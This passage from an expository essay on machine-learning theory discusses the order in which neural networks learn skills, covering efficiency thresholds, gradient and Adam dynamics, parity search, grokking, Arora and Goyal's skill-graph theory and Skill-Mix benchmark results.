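| 90 to 91 | A and B | 0.140 |
| 92 or more | A, B and C | 0.142 |

Skill C first appears in networks with a capacity of 2, B at 10 and A at 80. The skills therefore first appear in order of complexity as networks grow, but in order of efficiency as data grows. A network with a capacity of 80 lacks skill B, which a much smaller one has, so a larger network doesn't always have every skill a smaller one has. Such reversals matter less when each skill takes up only a small share of the network, because little capacity is left over.

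In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) partly justify using λ as a measure of size. They consider a message that first describes a network and then uses the network's predictions to encode the data. If the network can represent the true pattern in the data exactly, the message need be only about λ log n longer than the ideal one, and the extra length is mostly the description of the network. They also compressed Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by storing each parameter less precisely. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less compression, and with this method the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

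These results make it reasonable to think of λ as a measure of complexity in bits, but they concern whole networks and don't show that we can divide the bits among individual skills.

When complexity is measured in bits, the efficiency of memorising a fact depends only on its frequency p. Suppose a network has to memorise a person's birthplace. If guessing it adds 5 bits of loss, storing it takes about 5 bits of capacity and saves 5 bits whenever it comes up. A fact with twice as much information takes twice the capacity and saves twice as much, so the ratio Δ/λ is the same for both. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. When all the facts in a dataset are equally common, an ideal learner's loss falls linearly with capacity, even if some facts contain more information than others.

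Neural networks learn unrelated facts from most to least frequent, even when the facts vary in complexity. They can depart from this order only when some skills remove more loss per bit than others, as when one short rule covers many cases.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a network that can also store facts partially. The error on each fact falls exponentially with the memory allocated to it, and the frequencies of facts follow a power law. The best allocation gives common facts more memory than rare ones, so that all the stored facts contribute about equally to the remaining loss. The excess loss still falls as a power law in capacity, with the same exponent α as in the quantization model. The power law and the frequency order therefore don't require each fact to be stored either completely or not at all.

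Pan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of people, some of whom appeared more often than others. Small models improved only on the most common people, and larger ones also improved on rarer ones. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat up to a critical model size and then dropped sharply. In that case, every fact reduces the loss by about the same amount per unit of complexity, so there is no reason for one to be learned before another.

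During training, the loss at first fell on all the biographies, and only later did it become lower for common facts than for rare ones. Pan and colleagues interpret the first phase as learning syntax, which every sentence uses. They compare this with the tendency of networks to learn simple things first, but the comparison depends on how syntax is divided up. If it is one large skill, it is more complex than any single fact, and complexity order would put it later. All the orderings agree that syntax comes early if it is treated as many small patterns, each both common and simple.

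### Three hard cases

#### A rare fact

A simple fact that rarely comes up in the data has a low λ and a very low p. A network with unlimited capacity would learn it after enough examples, as with skill C, but one with limited capacity may never learn it because more efficient skills use up that capacity.

Gu and colleagues observed this when they mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture containing 20 per cent biographies until it had seen each person about 3,000 times, and it still got almost none of the facts right. A simple fact should need far fewer exposures, so the number of examples was probably not the obstacle. The same model did learn the facts when the proportion of biographies was higher.

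In their explanation, the biographies compete for capacity with everything else in the web text. Each additional unit of capacity that a model of size M uses for web text lowers the loss by an amount proportional to M^(−(α+1)), where α is the scaling exponent for web text. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a cutoff that falls at the same rate.

To test this, they divided 10,000 biographies into groups with different frequencies and found the rarest group that each size of model could learn. The measured exponent was 1.152, and the predicted exponent was 1.283. This means a model ten times larger learned facts roughly 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 times. The agreement is fairly close for a theory that treats trained networks as ideal learners.

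A second experiment changed the frequency of each fact but not its complexity. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues randomly discarded half of them but kept the proportion of biographies in the training data the same, each remaining person appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent of the biographies, accuracy was almost zero. This is strong evidence for an efficiency cutoff, but all these facts have much the same form. The experiments therefore test the effect of p, and provide little evidence about whether doubling λ would have the opposite effect.

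#### A common but intricate algorithm

Skill A needs 709 relevant examples, many more than B or C, but one example in ten uses it, so the network sees them quickly. Frequent use can make up for complexity if the network is large enough, but with a capacity below 80, no amount of use would help.

Michaud acknowledged in 2026 that mechanisms that are often useful but hard to learn may appear only at large scale. This is an important departure from the original model, in which even small networks learn the most used quanta. If "hard to learn" means a high λ, efficiency order already allows for this. It might instead mean that the solution is simple but hard for gradient descent to find, which λ doesn't measure.

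Gu and colleagues found that learning a simple procedure can have the same kind of threshold as learning facts. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document that mentioned slopes with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. They then mixed this collection with ordinary web text. Models below a certain size, or trained on too small a share of the mathematical text, failed to learn the calculation. Above the threshold, accuracy rose quickly. They varied task frequency and model size, but not the complexity of the procedure.

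A network can also take longer to learn an algorithm if it memorises the most common cases first, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with facts. Suppose that a table of memorised cases with λ = 20 covers 60 per cent of the uses of skill A. Its threshold is 20/0.06, or about 333, so the network acquires it at about 2,620 data points. Replacing the table with the full algorithm then adds 60 to the complexity but lowers the loss by only another 0.04, which gives a threshold of 1,500. The network therefore learns the algorithm at about 14,400 data points instead of 7,090. A shortcut can thus roughly double the data that an algorithm needs without changing the algorithm's complexity or frequency.

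#### Shared circuitry

Complexities no longer add when two skills use the same parameters. For example, if the excess loss is w₁² + w₂² for one skill and w₁² + w₃² for another, each skill has λ = 1 by itself. Their combined excess loss, 2w₁² + w₂² + w₃², has λ = 3/2, not 2, because the shared parameter counts only once.

A shared component can remove the order between skills. Suppose two skills each lower the loss by 1 on 1 example in 100, and each has λ = 10, of which 8 comes from a component they share. Separately, each has a threshold of 1,000 and would need about 9,120 data points. Together they lower the loss by 0.02 and have λ = 12, which gives a threshold of 600. The posterior therefore acquires both at about 5,120 data points, when neither skill alone would lower the loss enough to justify its complexity.

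Ranking skills one at a time by pΔ/λ would miss this, because a skill's efficiency would depend on which others the network had already learned. One would have to compare every possible combination of skills. If one of the two skills were much more common, the network could learn it first, and the λ of the other would then fall from 10 to 2. Neither the second skill's use frequency nor its complexity when learned alone would predict how early the network learned it.

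## Order in training time: gradients, optimisers and hard searches

A skill can be worth its complexity long before a network learns it. Efficiency order ranks skills by whether they justify their complexity for a given amount of data, but a step of gradient descent depends only on the gradient of the loss at the current parameters. That gradient is usually larger for skills that come up often. It doesn't depend on the complexity of the finished skill, and for some simple skills it is almost zero for most of the search.

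### Why rare skills take longer

Suppose each skill depends on one parameter, w, which starts at 0 and has to reach a target S. On examples that use the skill, let the excess loss be ½(S − w)², so that learning the skill reduces the loss by Δ = S²/2. If a fraction p of all examples use the skill, it contributes ½p(S − w)² to the average loss.

The slope of this contribution is −p(S − w), so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η raises w by ηp(S − w). In other words, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηp. After T steps the error is about e^(−ηpT) of its original size, and bringing it down to a fraction δ takes

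T ≈ ln(1/δ) / (ηp)

Learning time is therefore proportional to 1/p. It doesn't depend on the gain, which cancels out, or on λ. For the invented skills A, B and C, the times are in the ratio 10 : 25 : 500, so gradient descent learns them in order of frequency, whereas efficiency order would put B before A.

This calculation applies directly to a simple language model analysed by Kunstner and Bach (2025) in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. The model predicts each token from the one before it, using separate parameters for each preceding token, and the curvature of the loss in those parameters equals that token's frequency. If frequencies fall as k^(−(α+1)), the paper's result amounts to a power law in training steps with exponent α/(α+1), the same exponent as in the quantization model. But the bigram model has no quanta, and its error on every token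 shrinks smoothly from the first step. The exponent is therefore no better evidence for discrete skills here than it was for Hutter's lookup table.

Word frequencies fall more slowly than that, roughly as 1/k, and the power law then breaks down. With a vocabulary of d tokens, the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as d^(1−ε). Training therefore produces a rough model quickly but needs a number of steps almost proportional to vocabulary size to produce a good one, because rare words make up so much of the text.

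### Two layers: frequency times strength

In a network with several layers, the strength of a skill is a product of parameters, which changes what determines the order in which skills are learned. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works this out for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. A single layer could compute anything such a network can, but it would learn differently.

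They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its singular value, s, measures the strength of the link. If u is how much of the mode a two-layer network has learned, then

du/dt = 2ηu(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is near 0, then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. The time this takes is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the network learns strong modes first. In a single-layer network trained on the same data, all the modes develop at about the same time.

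The singular value already combines an association's frequency with its strength. The correlation matrix is a sum over training examples, so doubling either how often an association appears or the size of its output pattern doubles its contribution. The solvable model of multitask sparse parity by Nam and colleagues has the same form: learning speed depends on the product of a skill's frequency p and the size S of its target output. Learning the skill reduces squared error by Δ = S²/2, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/(p√Δ).

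Ordering by p√Δ is a compromise between ordering by frequency (p) and by usefulness (pΔ). In the example from the discussion of the Q Sequence, one quantum helps on 1 example in 100 with a gain of 0.1, and the other helps on 1 in 500 with a gain of 1. The second is twice as useful, but p√Δ is about 0.0032 for the first and 0.0020 for the second, so a two-layer network of this kind would learn the less useful one first.

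#### Broad categories before narrow ones

A later paper by the same team, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), applied the result to learning about living things. A network received the name of an item, such as a canary or an oak, and had to produce its properties. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one item from another. The broad distinctions came first because they explain more of the data and so have larger singular values.

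For data in which separate categories are hidden among irrelevant items and properties, they derived a measure called category coherence:

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

Here K_o of the N_o items belong to the category, K_f of the N_f properties are typical of it, and SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) measures how much more often those properties occur inside the category than outside. If the coherence C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 shared properties has a coherence of about 1.26. A category of 20 items with 80 shared properties has the same coherence, but one of 20 items with 40 shared properties has a coherence below 1, so the network doesn't learn it.

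The number of items acts much like use frequency, while the number of properties and the signal-to-noise ratio act like gain. A category can make up for being rare by being more informative. The derivation doesn't use complexity, although learning broad categories before narrow ones resembles complexity ordering.

#### Simple solutions first

Deep linear networks nevertheless move from simple solutions to complex ones. On each plateau, the network has learned only some of the modes. These plateaus lie near saddles, points where the slope is zero but some direction still leads downhill. As training moves from one saddle to the next, the network learns more modes, which raises the rank of its solution (the number of modes in it).

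*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It defines a simple solution as one that a network can express with few hidden units, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, leave the first saddle when all the weights start small. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the ℓ-th layer's weights is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, or at least twice any other by the sixteenth layer. This supports simplicity at the start of training, but the result covers only the first escape.

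These results give a reason, independent of the Bayesian posterior, to expect networks to learn simple solutions first. The two notions of simplicity also seem to agree, at least for linear networks. A network that maps 100 inputs to 100 outputs through r hidden units should have λ = ½r(200 − r), which rises with r. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ for 20 values of r and found a curve of this shape, but with values a little over 10% lower.

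But the formula also implies that the modes are almost equally complex. Adding the first hidden unit raises λ by 99.5, and adding the second raises it by 98.5. Which mode the network learns first therefore depends on the singular values rather than on complexity. A network can go from simple solutions to complex ones while learning its individual skills in order of frequency and strength.

#### Overlapping stages, data and size

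The stages are often not sharply separated. In the model of Nam and colleagues, each subtask has a waiting time, during which its strength stays near zero, and a rise time, during which its strength grows to nearly its full value. Both times are proportional to 1/p.

If a subtask starts being learned at 5 per cent of full strength and finishes at 95 per cent, then with α = 0.4 the first subtask finishes before the second starts only if the initial strengths are below about 1/700 of the final ones. For the tenth to finish before the eleventh starts, the initial strengths would have to be about 10¹⁹ times smaller than the final ones. The network therefore learns many subtasks at once after the first few, although the more common ones stay ahead.

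In the solvable model, the order in which subtasks are learned over time follows from the equation, but the order in which a model of limited size learns them is an assumption. Such a model fills its units in order of frequency because Nam and colleagues gave it the most frequent subtasks to begin with. With limited data, a subtask that needs 800 relevant examples but has only 400 still reaches about 29 per cent of its full strength, so strength rises steeply with data instead of jumping at a threshold.

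### How the optimiser changes the spacing

People mostly train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a small network on two independent parity tasks with relative frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The second task took only about twice as long as the first, not ten times as long as the 1/p rule predicts, and it began to improve rapidly only when the first was finished. They call this the Domino effect.

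#### Why signs cause dominoes

The explanation starts from the Geometry model, in which each skill i corresponds to a direction in parameter space and the network's level at that skill, s_i, is how far it has moved in that direction. The loss is the sum of p_i(1 − s_i)² over all skills. The directions are random, so every skill involves nearly every parameter.

Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, moves each parameter by a fixed amount, using only the sign of its gradient. The gradient is the sum of one part from each skill. With two skills, if the common skill's part is ten times as large as the other's, the total has the same sign as the common skill's part in about 97 per cent of the parameters. Nearly all of each step therefore goes towards learning the common skill.

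As the network learns the common skill, that skill's part of the gradient shrinks. If the common skill is ten times as frequent as the rare one, their parts become equal when the common skill is about 90 per cent learned, assuming the rare one has hardly changed. The rare skill then determines most of the signs. Because the step size is fixed, the network now learns the rare skill about as fast as it learned the common one, however rare it is. In the Geometry model, the ratio of the two learning times levels off at 2 under sign descent, and the ratio for Adam falls between those for sign descent and plain gradient descent.

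The Resource model reduces this competition to one equation. Let u_i = 1 − s_i be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn. Then

du_i/dt = −η_eff × p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀)

where η_eff is an effective learning rate. The numerator is the skill's own gradient, and the sum in the denominator is the total over all skills. N₀ represents effort that goes to no skill at all. Liu and colleagues found that it rises with noise, with higher learning rates and with smaller batches.

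The denominator is the same for every skill, so it affects only the overall speed. For any two skills that start unlearned, the equation implies

u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁)

at all times. If skill 2 is rarer, u₂ is always larger than u₁, which means the network is always further from mastering it. Plain gradient descent on the same loss obeys the same relation. In these models, both methods pass through the same series of states in the same order, but the Resource model speeds up as the total gradient shrinks.

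Here is how much longer the rarer of two skills takes to reach 95 per cent, according to the equations:

| How many times more common the first skill is | Plain gradient descent | Resource model with N₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times as long | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 100 times | 2.0 times |

Frequency order survives, but frequency stops being a good guide to how long the wait will be.

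#### Two exponents for training steps

The Domino model takes this to its limit. It assumes no wasted effort and very unequal frequencies, so the network learns one skill at a time and each takes equally long. The n-th skill then arrives at a time proportional to n, whereas the quantization model has it arrive at a time proportional to n^(α+1). If the excess loss after n skills is proportional to n^(−α), the two models predict different exponents for training steps:

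| Model | Time to learn the n-th skill | Exponent for steps | Exponent when α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | Proportional to n^(α+1) | α/(α+1) | 0.29 |
| Domino model | Proportional to n | α | 0.40 |

The Domino model gives training steps and parameters the same scaling exponent. Liu and colleagues note that this is closer to a reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which found nearly equal exponents for parameters and data. They don't claim that the model fully describes scaling. It assumes that skills differ greatly in frequency, which can't hold far down a power law, where neighbouring skills are almost equally common.

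The Domino exponent doesn't need that assumption. For a long power-law list, the Resource equation gives the time to learn the first K skills as a sum of two terms, one proportional to K and the other to N₀K^(α+1). The first term dominates early in training, so the exponent is α even though many skills overlap. If N₀ stays constant, the second term eventually dominates and the exponent falls to α/(α+1). Very rare skills then take time proportional to 1/p again, and this shift comes sooner when training is noisier. Lowering the learning rate during training should delay the shift, because it reduces N₀.

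Liu and colleagues repeated the multitask parity experiment with four settings of Adam, and the exponents changed with the setting. The settings that performed best tended to give exponents between the two predictions. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.45 at α = 0.4, which is higher than both predictions, probably in part because the list of subtasks is finite.

The Geometry model also covers networks with fewer dimensions than skills, where the skills' directions have to overlap. Learning a common skill can then make the network worse at a rare one, even worse than guessing. With 1,000 skills whose frequencies fall as 1/k, the exponent for size was about 0.34, the same as for the Chinchilla models, whereas the quantization model would give 0. The match may well be a coincidence, but the result shows that interference between skills can change an exponent even when their frequencies stay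 the same.

#### When frequency order disappears

The Domino effect depends on skills sharing parameters. Liu and colleagues showed this with a loss made of four parts, weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each part depended on its own parameter, sign descent reduced all four at the same pace. When they rotated the problem so that every parameter affected every part, sign descent reduced the parts one after another. Plain gradient descent behaved the same way in both cases.

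In Kunstner and Bach's language model, each preceding token has its own parameters, which it doesn't share with other tokens. Under sign descent, a preceding token's frequency therefore doesn't affect how fast its parameters move. Training time depends instead on how far they have to move, which depends on how predictable the next token is. The total number of steps grows as the square root of the vocabulary size, rather than almost in proportion to it as under gradient descent. Kunstner and Bach estimate that this reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for typical vocabularies. Their predictions matched the results of training such a model on web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

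This is an exception to frequency order, but a limited one. The analysis uses the gradient over the whole dataset. In a small batch, most rare tokens don't occur, so frequency would still affect how often their parameters change. In large language models, only the first and last layers have parameters that belong to single tokens, and the layers between them are shared.

### Short solutions that are hard to find

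Parity is the clearest example of a simple solution that can be hard to find. The input has n bits, the answer is the parity of k of them, and the learner isn't told which k matter. The rule is short. With n = 100 and k = 3, there are 161,700 possible sets of bits, so about 17 yes-or-no questions would identify the right one.

A few examples are also enough, in principle. Each one rules out about half of the wrong sets, so the number needed grows only as k log n. For gradient-based training the cost is far higher, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. With a constant level of noise in the gradient, the number of steps must grow at least as

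n^(Ω(k))

which means as n raised to a power proportional to k. The reason is that different parities are completely uncorrelated, so a partly correct guess gives almost no slope to follow.

Search time and the complexity λ both increase with k, but they are far from proportional to each other. A network with one hidden layer can compute a parity of k bits with k hidden units, which takes about kn weights, and λ at a minimum of the loss can't exceed half the number of parameters. With n = 100, going from k = 3 to k = 4 raises that limit by about a third, from roughly 150 to 205, while the number of possible sets of k bits rises by a factor of 24.

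The difficulty also comes partly from the training method. If the examples contain no errors, an algorithm that solves simultaneous equations can find the right bits quickly, but the search is still hard for gradient descent. So a measure of the finished solution alone, such as λ, isn't enough to predict how long training will take to reach it.

#### How training finds a parity

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks solve small cases in about the time the theory allows. They tried 15 configurations of several types of network, with inputs of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, parities of k = 2 to 4 bits, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Learning time grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, but it grew faster for larger inputs.

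The networks in these runs do not seem to have found solutions by random search, although in most runs the error hardly changed for a long time and then fell quickly. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million runs of one set-up. The time to a solution also depended much more on the network's random starting weights than on the order of the examples.

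Their theoretical analysis suggests that training makes steady progress that the loss doesn't show. At the start, the average gradient is slightly different for the bits that matter, and training gradually amplifies this difference. This fits the quiet features that Naidu and colleagues later found in other algorithmic tasks. It is also evidence against the idea that SGD wanders randomly until it reaches a good region, an idea that partly motivates using the posterior as a model of training.

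The results of Nam and colleagues also show the gap between what the data determine and what training can find. Their inputs had 32 task bits, so about 12 examples of a subtask should nearly determine which three bits matter, but their network needed about 800. It also took 22 times as long to learn as the solvable model, which already contains the answer functions.

A single factor of 22 worked for all five subtasks because they were equally hard to find. If skills differ in how hard they are to find, each needs its own factor, h, and learning time under plain gradient descent becomes roughly proportional to h/p for skills of equal gain. Suppose that skill A is a parity-like algorithm with h = 100, while B and C have h = 1. The learning times for A, B and C are then in the ratio 1,000 : 25 : 500, so the skills are learned in the order B, C, A, which differs from the orders given by frequency,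 complexity and efficiency.

#### Hints from simpler parts

*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a more general measure of search difficulty, the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs a network has to discover at once. The parity of three bits, written as the product x₁x₂x₃ of values that are 1 or −1, has a leap of 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input.

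The main conjecture is that the time needed to learn a function of d inputs grows as d^max(leap, 2), apart from logarithmic factors. The study proves a version of this for certain two-layer networks under additional assumptions. With 100 inputs, the pure product would take on the order of a million steps and the longer function about 10,000, because the longer function's simpler terms guide training towards the relevant inputs.

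Changing the optimiser doesn't necessarily help with such searches. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares three optimisers (SGD with momentum, Adam and the newer Muon) on artificial tasks with several stages. On the tasks that combined many inputs or mixed several kinds of rule, accuracy on the fourth stage stayed near chance with all three. This wasn't clear from the overall scores, because a network could do fairly well without the hardest part. The Domino effect shortens the wait for a rare skill whose gradient is small but points the right way, though it can't do much when there is hardly any useful gradient.

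### Grokking: the efficient circuit comes later

In grokking, a network memorises its training data first and switches to a general method later in the same run, even though the general method is more efficient. Varma and colleagues explain the switch by weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that training usually includes. Once the network has a circuit for each method, the general circuit gradually replaces the memorising one because it needs smaller parameters and so incurs a smaller penalty.

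"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking needs three conditions: the network can form both a general circuit and a memorising one, the general circuit is more efficient, and the network learns the general circuit more slowly. The paper tests this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and the other correct only on the training examples. Training can change only how strongly the model uses each table.

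With all three conditions in place, the memorised table came first because it grew faster. The general table began to grow substantially much later, at about step 2,500, and then took over because it was more efficient. Making the general table less efficient kept it from growing. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss and there was no grokking.

Varma and colleagues set the difference in speed by hand, so the simulation doesn't explain it. They made each table's strength the product of two numbers, as in a two-layer linear network, and gave the general table a smaller starting value. In a real network, the general circuit may be slow because it has several parts that are of little use until they work together, much like the bits in a parity.

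The delay also depends on the optimiser. Liu and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 59, using 80 per cent of the possible sums. With sign descent, the network learned the general method much sooner than with Adam, and the delay almost disappeared. The task and the network were the same, so the efficiency of the possible circuits can't explain the difference.

#### Waiting times and free energy

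Lakkapragada used singular learning theory to try to predict the delay before a network groks. The proposal is based on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, under which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its activation energy. The delay would likewise depend exponentially on the difference in free energy between the memorising solution and the general one.

To test this, Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the possible sums. Only 168 of them grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the waiting time was related to the estimated difference in free energy. Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis, but the fitted line explained little of the variation. The paper's definitions also make it unclear whether a larger fall in free energy should lengthen or shorten the wait, which further weakens the agreement. The analysis leaves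 out the 332 networks that hadn't grokked, which removes the longest waits.

Lakkapragada ran a second test on 60 models of the kind in which Chen and colleagues had observed polygons. The slope went up or down depending on the method for identifying transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

The chemical analogy suggests using barrier height instead. In the Arrhenius law, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products, not on the difference in energy between them. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can stay unchanged for years at room temperature, even though forming water would release a lot of energy. The pentagon in the toy model may be similar, since SGD stayed there although the posterior strongly favoured the hexagon. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work.

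## Random skill graphs: how combinations of skills emerge

The orderings so far rank skills one at a time, but most text requires several skills at once. There are far more combinations of skills than any training text could contain, so a network that had to learn each combination separately would never learn most of them. But in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) conclude that, under their assumptions, as a language model's loss falls, its competence at combinations rises almost as fast as its competence at single skills.

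### Texts, skills and comprehension questions

Their theory treats language as a collection of texts, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. A skill graph links each text to the skills that a reader needs to understand it. The theory doesn't specify what the skills are or how they combine, but it makes three assumptions:

1. Every text needs exactly k skills, which come from independent random draws that favour common skills.
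2. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a text.
3. A model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.

Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on the texts that need it, so it can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas a network either has a quantum or lacks it. A failure on a text counts against all k of its skills, because the theory provides no way to identify which one caused it. This understates the model's competence at the other skills.

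The third assumption connects competence to loss. In a classic example sentence, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A person knows at once who feared violence, so if a model splits its probability evenly between the two groups, its loss of about 0.69 on that question is all excess.

This assumption has little formal support. Arora and Goyal prove that at any point in a text there is an artificial question on which the chance of an error is at most √(2ε), where ε is the excess loss at that point. Halving ε lowers this bound by only 29 per cent, but the theory requires errors to halve too.

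### How errors spread over skills

A model fails a text if its total loss on the text's questions is at least 1/2. Let θ be the fraction of texts that the model fails. Then θ is at most twice the average question loss, so it has to shrink as the loss falls.

The model's error rate on each skill would also be θ if the failed texts were a random sample. But the model has trained on text from the same source, so which texts it fails may depend on the skills they need. For equally common skills, the average error rate is still about θ, though the rates for individual skills can differ widely. With θ = 0.1, a fifth of the skills could have an error rate of 50 per cent while the rest had an error rate of zero.

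The randomness of the graph rules out the most uneven cases. Suppose a fraction α of the skills each had an error rate above e. (Here α is a fraction of skills, not the scaling exponent.)

1. Those skills would receive more than a share x = αe/θ of all the links from failed texts. By chance they would receive a share α.
2. For any one set of failed texts among N texts, the probability of such an excess is about 2^(−kθND), where D = x log₂(x/α) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − α)).
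3. The failed texts could be any set of the right size, and there are about 2^(NH) such sets, where H = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ).
4. If kθD is greater than H, there is almost certainly no set with that excess. Whichever texts the model fails, at most a fraction α of the skills have an error rate above e.

The number of ways to choose the skills doesn't matter, because the theory assumes far fewer skills than texts.

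With k = 8 skills per text, θ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, H is 0.469. An error rate of e = 0.31 gives x = 0.62 and D = 0.604, so kθD is 0.483, just above H. At least 80 per cent of the skills therefore have an error rate of 31 per cent or less, whereas averaging alone would allow 50 per cent. With 16 skills per text the limit falls to about 24 per cent, and with two the method gives no limit. At a fixed θ, the guarantee is stronger for more complex text because each failed text is linked to more skills.

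### From single skills to pairs

The same theorem covers composite skills:

1. Suppose a larger model has half the excess loss and fails only θ/2 of the texts.
2. Join the texts at random into twos, and count a joined text as failed if the model fails either half. At most a fraction θ of the joined texts fail.
3. Each joined text needs 2k random skills, which one can treat as k random pairs.
4. The theorem now applies with the same k and θ as before, except that its units are pairs of skills.

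If the loss halves, the guarantee that held for single skills therefore holds for pairs of skills. In the example, a model that fails 5 per cent of texts has an error rate of at most 31 per cent on at least 80 per cent of all pairs. For the same guarantee to hold for t-tuples, the loss has to fall by a factor of t.

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, excess loss roughly halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold, which should double the size of the skill combinations a model can handle. Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three such increases, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be able to handle most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10³² of these, counting different orders separately, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

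The example also requires that each text use at least eight skills and that there be many more texts than 8-tuples. No corpus contains 10³² texts, so the theorem has to refer to all the texts people might write, and the scaling law has to hold across them.

The theory infers that a network can combine skills but doesn't explain how it learns to. If nearly every new text needs a combination of skills that the model has never seen, a model with low loss on new texts must be able to handle unseen combinations. Arora and Goyal get the low loss from the scaling law, which they assume.

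### The order that follows

When some skills are more common than others, the theorem limits the total frequency of the failing skills instead of their number. Skills with an error rate above e can account for at most a share α of all the draws, so any skill with a larger share must have an error rate of e or less. As the loss falls, α shrinks for a given e, and the guarantee extends to rarer skills. With k = 8 and errors on 1 per cent of texts, the error rate is at most 30 per cent for any skill with more than about 0.9 per cent of the draws, which means a skill that appears in more than about 7 per cent of texts.

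For a single skill, simple counting gives a better bound. If a fraction p of texts use a skill, its error rate is at most θ/p, even if every failed text uses it. For the skill in the example, this bound is 14 per cent. This weak form of frequency order doesn't require a random graph. The graph adds a tighter limit on how many skills can fail together.

Composites follow in order of size, and among composites of the same size, those made of common skills come first.

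However, these orders are based on lower limits on competence, so a model may learn a rare skill long before the theory guarantees it. If two skills both have shares below α, the theory doesn't predict which comes first. A model can also become good at a particular pair of skills before it is good at either one, because competence at a skill is an average over all the texts that need it, including those that combine it with something harder.

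#### Pairs as separate quanta

The quantization model leads to a very different forecast if each pair of skills is a separate quantum. Suppose two skills each help on 1 example in 1,000, independently. Both then help on 1 example in a million. If a network needs 100 relevant examples to learn a quantum, it learns each skill after about 100,000 examples but the pair only after about 100 million, a thousand times more. In the skill graph, by contrast, a tenfold increase in data and parameters gives pairs the guarantee that single skills had.

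The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the skill-graph guarantee covers most pairs but doesn't specify which ones. A model could fail every text that needs this pair and still satisfy the theorem, since those texts are only a millionth of the total. The two accounts do disagree about whether networks learn combinations one by one. If they did, the loss on text full of new combinations would fall much more slowly, and the theory's premise would be wrong. Testing models on combinations they haven't seen is therefore a good way to choose between the accounts.

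### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is such a test. It uses 101 language skills that have an entry or listing on Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model gets a random topic and t random skills, with definitions and examples, and has to illustrate all the skills in at most t − 1 sentences. Another model grades the result.

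Here is how often three models of the time got full marks in at least one of three attempts, with GPT-4 as the grader:

| Skills requested (t) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.04 | Not tested |
| 6 | 0.29 | Not tested | Not tested |

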